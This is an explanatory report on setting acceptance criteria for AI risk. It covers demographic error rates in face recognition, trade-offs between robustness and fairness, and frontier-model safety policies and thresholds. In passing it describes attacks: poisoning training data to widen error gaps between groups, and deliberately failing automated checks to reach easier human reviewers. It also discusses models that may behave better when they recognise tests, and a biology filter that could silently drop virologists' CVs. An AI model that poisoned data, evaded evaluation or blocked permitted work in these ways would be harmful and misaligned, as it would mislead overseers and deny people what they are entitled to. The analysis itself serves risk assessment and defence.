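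| Country of birth | Measured false match rate | The same, per million comparisons | Per million after raising the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 | 42 | 6 |
| Mexico | 1 in 2,600 | 385 | 60 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 | 625 | 97 |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 | 645 | 100 |

At the original threshold, the algorithm's nominal rate is more than three times better than the limit, but its rate for men born in Ghana is over six times worse.

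Raising the threshold solves that problem but also rejects more genuine users. The increase depends on the algorithm. Suppose the false non-match rate rises from 1%, the limit for opening an account, to 5%, the recommended limit for logging in. For every million attempts by genuine users, 40,000 more fail. For every million attempts by impostors of the same sex, age and origin as the person they impersonate, 545 fewer succeed against men born in Ghana and 35 fewer against men born in Poland. If the extra rejections are spread evenly, both groups face the same increase, but the reduction in successful impostor attempts is about fifteen times larger for men born in Ghana.

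The change also moves risk between the service and its users. A false match can let a stranger take over someone's account or claim benefits in their name, and the agency often bears part of the loss. The agency loses little from a false rejection if the user gives up. An agency that looks only at its own losses would therefore set the threshold too high. In other uses, a missed match harms different parties. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives the example of a person who was refused a visa and applies again under another name. If a search of earlier photos misses the match, the applicant benefits and the country may be worse off.

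Raising the threshold meets the absolute limit for logging in but not the relative limit for opening an account. After the change, the four groups average 66 false matches per million, so the relative limit allows no group more than 82, and the men born in Vietnam and Ghana still exceed it. If a higher threshold reduces every group's rate by the same factor, the ratios between groups don't change, so it can close a relative gap only if it affects the groups differently.

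A provider can make the measured rate look better by choosing easier pairs. For most pairs from different regions of the world, Grother's figures are below 1 in 100,000. A test that pairs people at random would include many such comparisons, but an impostor is unlikely to choose the document of someone who looks nothing like him. NIST therefore says that the two people in a test comparison should be of similar age, sex and ethnicity, and a performance requirement should specify this too.

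Better technology can avoid some of these trade-offs. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that the two kinds of error have different causes. False non-matches depend strongly on picture quality, which suffers when, for example, a camera underexposes dark skin or points too high for a short person. Better lighting and an adjustable camera can correct these problems without increasing false matches. False matches differ between groups even in excellent pictures, partly because the training data may contain too few people from some groups, so the developer has to improve the algorithm.

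How much the rate of wrong matches differs between demographic groups depends heavily on the algorithm. In NIST's December 2025 results for searches of a photo collection, one algorithm wrongly matched East Asian women about 200 times as often as Eastern European women. For another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that for Eastern European women. The collection contained 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which gave the software more chances to match East Asian women wrongly, but this explains only a small part of the 200-fold difference.

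More accurate algorithms also leave more room to raise the threshold. By 2020, the best ones falsely rejected 0.25 to 0.35% of visa photos at a false match rate of 1 in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report*. A group with 20 times that false match rate would still have a rate of 1 in 50,000. Selfies taken in poor light are harder to match than visa photos, so a provider can't assume the same results. But it would need a good reason to use an algorithm with which it has to choose between its users' access and their security.

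### When protection against attack causes other errors

Limits on login attempts are a simple example of one measure weakening another. NIST allows five failed attempts in a row before it requires delays, or ten if the system has attack detection that meets the requirements. The extra attempts help genuine users with bad cameras, but also attackers with masks. If a mask succeeds in 7% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the attacker's chance of getting in rises from 30% within five attempts to 52% within ten. Adding detection and allowing ten attempts is still worthwhile if a mask would nearly always work without detection, but the provider has to calculate the combined effect of the two measures to know that.

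In machine learning, making a model more resistant to attack can lower its ordinary accuracy. Suppose a model can use one strong cue that is right 95% of the time, and many faint cues that together are right almost always. An attacker who can make only small changes can't alter the strong cue but can reverse all the faint ones. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that, in such a setting, a model with ordinary accuracy 1 − δ has an accuracy under attack of at most

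p/(1 − p) × δ,

where p is the reliability of the strong cue. With p = 0.95, a model that is right 99% of the time on ordinary inputs is right at most 19 × 0.01 = 19% of the time under attack. A model that uses only the strong cue is right 95% of the time in both cases. The developer therefore has to give up four points of ordinary accuracy to gain at least 76 points under attack. Real data don't always have this structure, so the theorem proves that the conflict can be unavoidable, not that it always is.

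The loss of accuracy can also be uneven. The usual way to harden an image classifier is *adversarial training*, in which the developer alters training pictures to fool the model and teaches it the right answers. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Be Robust or to Be Fair*, trained a model this way on a standard set of small photographs. It recognised 93% of the cars and 65% of the cats in ordinary pictures, but only 67% and 17% under attack. Ordinary training produced smaller differences in accuracy on ordinary pictures. These categories are objects and animals, but a model that analyses people could have the same problem with faces that are harder to tell apart. A provider that hardens a model should therefore repeat its tests for differences between groups, with and without an attack.

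Hardening a system against attack doesn't always measurably reduce its performance. In NIST's 2023 test of software that detects masks and similar tricks, ROC.ai's product missed no attacks of one type and raised no false alarms, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation*. The same evaluation reports results by demographic group.

Newer attacks are generally harder to detect. One is the *morph*, a passport photo that blends two faces so that two people can use the same passport. Grother reports that software trained on one program's morphs can recognise them from the photo alone, but doesn't generalise to unfamiliar morphing methods. Comparing the passport photo with a live picture generalises better.

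NIST's 2025 guidelines recommend that people review the results of software that detects forged media, because the software makes errors. But Grother's 2026 presentation describes face recognition software as far better than people at comparing strangers' faces, especially when the reviewer is tired, untrained or unfamiliar with the demographic group. If the forgery detector sends more people from one group to manual review, reviewers who seldom see faces from that group could make more mistakes about them. An attacker could also fail the automatic comparison on purpose to reach a reviewer who is easier to fool. NIST requires reviewers to be trained, including on people who look alike, and assessed every year. A provider should also measure reviewers' error rates for each group and include them in the overall residual risk.

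### Attacks that cause discrimination

An attack can harm one group more than another even if the attacker doesn't care who the victims are. Suppose a man has photos of 1,000 stolen identity documents, all belonging to men of his own age and country of birth. He uses a copy of the algorithm to find out whether he can pass for any of them. With the false match rates Grother reported, his chance of at least one match is

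1 − (1 − 1/24,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4%

if he was born in Poland, and about 48% if he was born in Ghana. (This again treats the comparisons as independent.) He needs no mask, and a limit on attempts doesn't stop him because he searches on his own computer. Criminals who used this method would succeed mostly against people from groups with high false match rates. The provider might record the thefts as a security problem and the difference in false match rates as a fairness problem, and judge both acceptable without noticing that one makes the other worse.

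Other attackers may want to cause discrimination. Solans, Biggio and Castillo showed in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that someone who adds suitable records to the training data can make a model's errors differ more between groups. Suppose somebody does this to the program that ranks job applicants, and its false negative rate for a group that makes up 5% of the qualified applicants rises from 10% to 50%. The overall rate rises only from 10% to 12%. The provider could miss the attack in three separate tests:

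- The test of overall accuracy may allow 12%.
- The test for differences between groups may have taken place before the program was retrained on the poisoned data.
- The test for hidden instructions counts attackers who win an interview for themselves, and this attacker doesn't apply for a job.

The threat model should therefore include an attacker who wants to harm a group, and the test should measure the attack's success by the resulting difference in error rates between groups. The provider also needs to repeat this comparison after every retraining.

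### Separate limits

NIST sets a separate limit for each kind of error. Testers can check each limit on its own, and nobody has to decide how many rejected applicants are as bad as one stolen identity. Separate limits also stop a provider from making up for poor security with good accuracy. This argument is strong when the harms fall on different people, because a rejected applicant gains nothing from another applicant's convenience.

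The limits mislead when risks accumulate, as in the chain that rejects 10.9% of genuine applicants. A relative limit can also favour the worse of two systems. Suppose system A has a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 overall and 1 in 50,000 for the worst-off group, while system B has a rate of 1 in 10,000 for everybody. System A fails the 25% rule and system B passes, although the false match rate is at least five times lower with A for every group. A provider choosing between these two systems today would therefore protect nobody by choosing B, though one could defend the rule as pressure on developers to correct differences that they would otherwise ignore.

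Checking many limits also takes a lot of data. Telling a group's false non-match rate of 0.75% from an overall rate of 0.6% takes about 10,000 independent comparisons from that group. *Statistical Methods for Assessing Differences in False Non-Match Rates Across Demographic Groups* (Schuckers, 2022) uses simulations to study how the margin of error depends on factors such as the number of people, the number of attempts per person and the correlation between those attempts. Biometric Update reports that the Homeland Security test of selfies against documents included just over 1,000 comparisons of genuine pairs across all groups. That is enough to find a poor product but not to check the 25% rule.

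### A weighted sum

A provider can instead give each kind of harm a weight, multiply it by the expected number of cases and choose the system or threshold with the lowest total. This requires the provider to state how bad it considers one harm relative to another, a judgement that any choice of threshold implies but that separate limits allow it to leave unstated. In the example above, the higher threshold causes 40,000 extra rejections per million genuine attempts and prevents 545 false matches per million impostor attempts against men born in Ghana. If impostor and genuine attempts were equally common, raising the threshold would be worthwhile only if one false match were at least as bad as about 73 rejections. If one attempt in 1,000 came from an impostor, a false match would have to be at least as bad as about 73,000 rejections.

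Like a cost–benefit calculation, the sum does not depend on who is harmed. If 99% of the users were men born in Poland and 1% were men born in Ghana, the average false match rate at the original threshold would be 48 per million, barely above the 42 for the majority. Minimising the sum would probably leave the minority exposed, because protecting them would inconvenience 99 times as many people.

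The result also depends on how the provider scales the quantities. The *Fairness Discrepancy Rate*, proposed by scientists at the Swiss institute Idiap, combines the largest differences between groups in the two error rates:

1 − [α × difference in false match rates + (1 − α) × difference in false non-match rates].

A score of 1 is perfect, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The false match rates for Ghana and Poland differ by 0.0006, and the false non-match rates in NIST's example, 0.6% and 0.75%, differ by 0.0015. With equal weights, these differences give a score of 0.99895. If the provider eliminated the fifteenfold gap in false matches, the score would rise only to 0.99925. Equal weights therefore give false matches almost no influence on the score, because they are so much rarer than false non-matches.

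NIST's *Inequity Rate* multiplies ratios instead of adding differences. With equal weights, it is the square root of the product of the two ratios. Here the ratios are 15.5 and 1.25, so the score is 4.4, where 1 would be perfect. This score makes the large gap obvious, but a ratio doesn't show whether both rates are dangerously high or negligibly low. *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (2022) applied both measures to real error rates because hardly anyone had used them in practice or audited them on a large scale. Anyone who reports such a score should also publish the rates used to calculate it.

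### Strict priority for some harms

Under strict priority, the provider first reduces the most serious harm and considers lesser harms only to choose between systems that reduce that harm equally well. No number of small inconveniences can then outweigh a death or a grave violation of someone's rights. Strict priority suits the view that some rights cannot be traded off, and it resembles the severity-first approach of Gil Gasiola and colleagues.

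Taken literally, the rule is useless for choosing a match threshold, because the provider would have to accept thousands more rejections to prevent one more false match, until the system rejected everybody. The usual correction is to give the serious harm priority only until its risk falls to a set limit. For example, the provider might first reduce the false match rate to 1 in 10,000 in every group and then reject as few genuine users as possible.

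The order of priority also needs a reason that holds for the particular service. NIST notes that operators usually choose a threshold with few false matches, because a rejected user can try again or log in another way. This reason is convincing where another way exists, and NIST requires one for logging in. It is much weaker for someone who needs emergency benefits from a service with no office or telephone line. A false rejection could then be worse than a false match, and a provider that copied the usual order would give priority to preventing the less serious error. NIST also recognises that an attacker may use strict limits on attempts to lock the genuine user out.

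The three methods work better in combination. The provider can set limits, both absolute and for each group, on the harms that nobody should have to bear, and use a weighted sum only to choose among the systems that meet them. The provider then needs acceptance criteria for the overall residual risk. For face verification, one criterion could limit the share of genuine applicants in each group who still have no account after retries and manual reviews. Another could limit the success rate of the best attack that testers can find by any route. These figures must come from tests of the whole service, because the failures of its parts are seldom independent.

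## Acceptance criteria for general-purpose models

The same language model can write a birthday poem, rank job applicants or summarise a patient's medication. The company that trains such a *general-purpose model* can't derive an error rate the way Pai did for the braking system, because that calculation started from a known use. A wrong date is harmless in a poem but could kill someone in a medication record, and the company doesn't know in advance how often people will use the model for either. It could set its limits for the most dangerous use, but then the model would have to be good enough for hospitals before anyone could use it, even for poems.

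Developers have settled on asking whether a general-purpose model could help cause a catastrophe if somebody used its abilities to the full. Their safety policies define *capability thresholds*, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes as the points at which "specific AI capabilities would pose severe risk and require new mitigations". METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve developers with such policies. Each threshold comes with safeguards. For instance, if a model could help someone with a basic science degree make a known chemical weapon, the developer has to filter requests and protect the model against theft.

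### The acceptance step in the EU Code of Practice

The AI Act regulates AI systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability, according to the European Parliament's timeline. The rules for models have applied since August 2025, more than two years before those for programs that rank applicants. Makers of the most advanced models must manage *systemic risks*, which are large-scale risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. They can do so by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which covers these risks in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The chapter assumes that only 5 to 15 companies will have these duties.

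A company that follows the chapter takes these steps before it releases a model:

1. It identifies the systemic risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of many people or of important decision-makers.
2. It estimates the probability and severity of each. The estimate can be a range of percentages and euros, or just a word such as "moderate".
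3. It compares the model with *risk tiers* that it has defined itself. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, though they may also take in the model's tendencies or estimates of risk. At least one tier must lie above anything the model has reached.
4. It adds a *safety margin* for what the tests may have missed, for later improvements to the model, and for safeguards that people may get round.
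5. It decides whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. If they aren't, it may not proceed until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment.

The margin can change which safeguards a model needs. Suppose a company sets the threshold for a tier at 60 solved tasks out of 100, and its model solves 45. The company thinks a skilled user could get the model to solve another 10, and that new tools will add 10 more within a year. That makes 65, so the company should already have the safeguards for that tier.

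The last step covers development as well as release, and the company may have to withdraw a model already on sale. It must also tell the EU's AI Office why it considers the risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would make that reasoning fail. This is useful because it gives the office something to check later. But the company still chooses the tiers, the margin and the level of risk it accepts, much as a provider does under prEN 18228. Signing the Code does not give the company a presumption of conformity, which only a harmonised standard can do. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested such a standard for general-purpose models.

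### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

Anthropic's first policy, of 2023, was the strictest of its kind. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the company promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do in any case from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". Its reason is that if careful developers stop and others don't, the least careful will set the pace.

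The recommendations ask a developer for a "strong argument" that its model won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic explains in regular risk reports whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. If it has a clear lead over its competitors, it promises to delay a very capable model until it can make the strong argument. If all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards, it promises to delay such a model until its own safeguards match theirs. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

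OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's own method and states its aim to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that phrase as one of the things the new version made stricter. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) applies the method to Californian law and the EU Code. It has a section on deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and tiers for the same four risks as the Code. When it published this document, OpenAI (2026) said that the older framework "remains the foundation for how we define and operationalize our approach".

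One critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards don't specify what level of assurance counts as "sufficiently". Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI said it would consider releasing even a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

Google describes its *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) as "a set of protocols that aims to address severe risks". The framework relies on *critical capability levels*, to which Google has now added "tracked" levels in some areas. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the process includes "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new version an improvement but finds that it still depends on internal judgement, with little accountability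 to outsiders.

OpenAI and Anthropic differ most clearly from the Code in how they treat rivals' releases. Under the Code, a company may go ahead "only" if it has found the risks acceptable, regardless of what other companies have released. OpenAI and Anthropic both leave room to argue that a model adds little to a danger that exists anyway. Even if that is true of every release, the total risk can grow substantially. If existing models carry a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe a year, and each new model is allowed to increase the risk at the time by a tenth, ten releases can raise it to 2.6 in 1,000.

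Anthropic has some protection against this drift. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any decision that depends mainly on such a comparison. For its novel weapons threshold, Anthropic also measures a model's help against a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so the baseline doesn't rise with each release.

The Code also makes some use of comparisons. Providers have lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable earlier one, which may have been on the market before the Code existed. This resembles the French railway rule that a new system must be at least as good as the old one, and it has the same weakness, because the old one may never have been judged acceptable.

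### Thresholds stated as risk

Capability alone is a poor measure of danger. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two models are the same underneath. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. A threshold based only on capability would treat the two alike, although they differ in who can use them and what they will help with.

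Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung propose an alternative in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), drawing on practice in other industries. A *risk threshold* is an explicit limit on how much risk is acceptable. For example, a model may not raise the yearly probability of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Anyone who sets a capability threshold also judges how much risk is acceptable, by deciding that abilities below the threshold are safe enough. Stating that judgement openly lets outsiders dispute it and compare it with the risks society accepts from dams or chemical plants.

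The usual reply is that nobody can estimate these probabilities reliably. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung largely accept this. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set their capability thresholds, but for now rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions about a model.

A company can make the connection explicit by pairing a *risk indicator*, which measures how dangerous the model's help would be, with a *control indicator*, which measures how well the safeguards hold. Take an invented limit of one additional mass-casualty attack in 10,000 years, and suppose that ten groups a year try to use the model for one. Then

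additional attacks per year = 10 × share of groups that get past the safeguards × increase in a group's chance of success.

| Increase in a group's chance of success (risk indicator) | Share of groups that may get past the safeguards (control indicator) |
|---|---|
| 0.001 percentage points | 100% |
| 0.01 percentage points | 10% |
| 0.1 percentage points | 1% |
| 1 percentage point | 0.1% |

Each row pairs a capability threshold with its matching safeguard, and the table shows where both came from. It also shows how uncertain the figures are. If there are 100 groups instead of ten, every figure in the second column falls by a factor of ten. No experiment can measure the first column, because testers can't let people attempt a real attack. The last figure in the second column could in principle be measured, but by the rule of three this would require about 3,000 independent teams of attackers,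 and all of them would have to fail.

The sceptics are right that such a calculation shouldn't decide a release by itself, but it does show which of its guessed inputs matters most. A company that sets only a capability threshold has to guess the same unknown quantities, but doesn't write its guesses down.

Companies currently express these risks in words rather than numbers. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, sets out an argument about *misalignment*, meaning that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. It claims that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely". Four supporting claims, each based on different evidence, call it "unlikely" or only "somewhat unlikely". Several weak reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent, but they add up to much less if they share a flaw, as with the 12 pictures of the same muddy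 sign. The supporting claims could share a flaw if the model behaves well because it recognises tests, a possibility the report lists among its limitations.

### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the novel-weapons threshold

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 after judging that it did not cross CB-2, the higher of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-2 concerns novel weapons with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team that would otherwise need one of the few hundred leading specialists to develop such a weapon could use the model instead.

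Anthropic put the CB-2 threshold in writing before it assessed Mythos 5, but the threshold contains no test score. Anthropic's first policy specified tests in advance and included a safety buffer meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale. The company dropped both in October 2024, saying that fixed tests can miss new dangers and that the science was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. It also revised the wording of CB-2 on 26 May 2026 to fit the danger better. In June it judged that Mythos 5 was below the threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

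For Mythos 5.2, expert teams worked with the model for 16 hours on research tasks chosen as harmless stand-ins, one of them about viruses that infect bacteria. The results, as quoted by Mowshowitz, point in different directions:

- Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce their reports without the model. For Claude Opus 5.5 the figure was 8.4.
- Of 16 participants in the virus task, 13 said they couldn't have finished in time without the model.
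- No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model cited literature of little relevance and overestimated how new its ideas were.

The model would have crossed the threshold if the limit had been ten working days saved, but not if it had been a feasibility score of 5 out of 10. Anthropic had published neither limit, so the verdict depended on how its experts weighed the evidence. Feasibility seems the better guide, because a quick plan that wouldn't work can't replace a specialist. Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but describes such assessments as "a function of vibes" and asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold. He also doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, had already pointed out how much the decision depended on labour-intensive trials with people.

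The threshold didn't determine the safeguards either. Anthropic judged Fable 5 to be below CB-2 but still launched it with almost all biology queries blocked, because helpful and harmful requests are hard to tell apart. This cautious choice made the CB-2 judgment matter less.

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. In Anthropic's example, if computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, progress is ninefold, and at double speed it would be 81-fold.

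This threshold has caused more dispute than CB-2. In February Anthropic (2026) conceded that ruling it out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company clarified the definition in April and revised it in July. Under the revised definition, AI that doubles the speed of research doesn't cross the threshold if other sources of progress slow down by half, because overall progress is then no faster. Mowshowitz objects to the decision that Mythos 5.2 hasn't crossed it, and cites an estimate by METR that AI speeds up research and development inside Anthropic about 1.9 times, and possibly 3 times. Anthropic can reasonably answer that faster research is not the same as faster progress, a distinction its policy already makes. But the company redefined the limit twice in a few months while approaching it, which gives outsiders little assurance.

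### Limits on behaviour

A model can stay below both of these thresholds and still deceive its users or go beyond the task they gave it. Anthropic's policy addresses this danger separately, by recommending that developers make a strong argument that their systems won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. That argument would probably include evidence that the models don't tend to deceive or manipulate users, but the policy sets no maximum rate for such behaviour.

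A maximum would be easier to set here than for weapons, because testers can count how often a model exceeds its instructions, just as they count successful attacks. The company can turn this count into an acceptance criterion by fixing the highest permitted rate before the test. That rate would still need a safety margin, because a model that recognises tests may behave better in them than in actual use.

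### What remains for the maker of a hiring tool

Suppose the provider of the ranking program builds it on one of these models. The model's maker has judged the risks of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control acceptable, but has not examined the risk that the program overlooks qualified people with a career break. By its own terms, the Code applies only to makers of models. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, the provider has to carry out the whole Article 9 analysis for its own product.

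| Subject | What the model's maker can do | What the hiring tool's provider still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Missed applicants | Report general test scores | Set and test a false negative rate for its own jobs and languages |
| Women and men | Test whether changing a name changes the answer | Compare error rates among real applicants and justify any gap for the job |
| Hidden instructions | Make the model more resistant | Test with CVs and limit what the program can open or send |
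| Dangerous biology | Block risky requests | Check what the block does to harmless applications |

The last row is easy to miss. A safeguard that blocks most questions about biology might also stop the program from reading a virologist's CV. If 20 of 1,000 applicants work with viruses and the program drops them all without considering them, the overall figures barely change. In reducing one risk, the model's maker has created another that only the provider can detect.

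The maker of a model must send its full risk report to the AI Office but has to publish a summary only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk, so a provider may also get less information than it expects. The report must explain the maker's assumptions about how others would build the model into their systems. A provider should ask for those assumptions, since its own use may contradict them.

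### Why model-level thresholds seldom cover discrimination

The Code gives non-discrimination as an example of what companies should consider when identifying systemic risks, and lists "discriminatory bias" among the tendencies that can cause them. But discrimination is not one of the four risks that companies must assess, and neither OpenAI's tiers nor Anthropic's thresholds include it.

This is partly because these policies look for new dangers. A systemic risk under the Code must be specific to the most advanced capabilities. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", among other conditions. Employers discriminated long before they had computers, and a simple program that counts keywords can discriminate too.

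A capability threshold is also the wrong test for discrimination, because any model that can read a CV is able to mark down women and would therefore exceed it. Acceptance should be based on how often a model does so in a particular use and whether the job justifies the difference. Both depend on the job and the applicants, which the model's developer does not know.

These are good reasons to let the hiring tool's provider set the final limit, but weaker reasons to set no limit on the model. If 30 competing hiring tools use the same model, and it slightly favours one group of applicants, each provider might find a gap too small to act on, yet an applicant would meet the same bias at every employer. Only the model's maker could correct it for all of them. The Code already allows the maker to treat such a risk as systemic and to set a criterion for it that isn't based on capability. The maker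 could start by setting in advance how often the model's answer may differ when only the stated sex in a CV changes.
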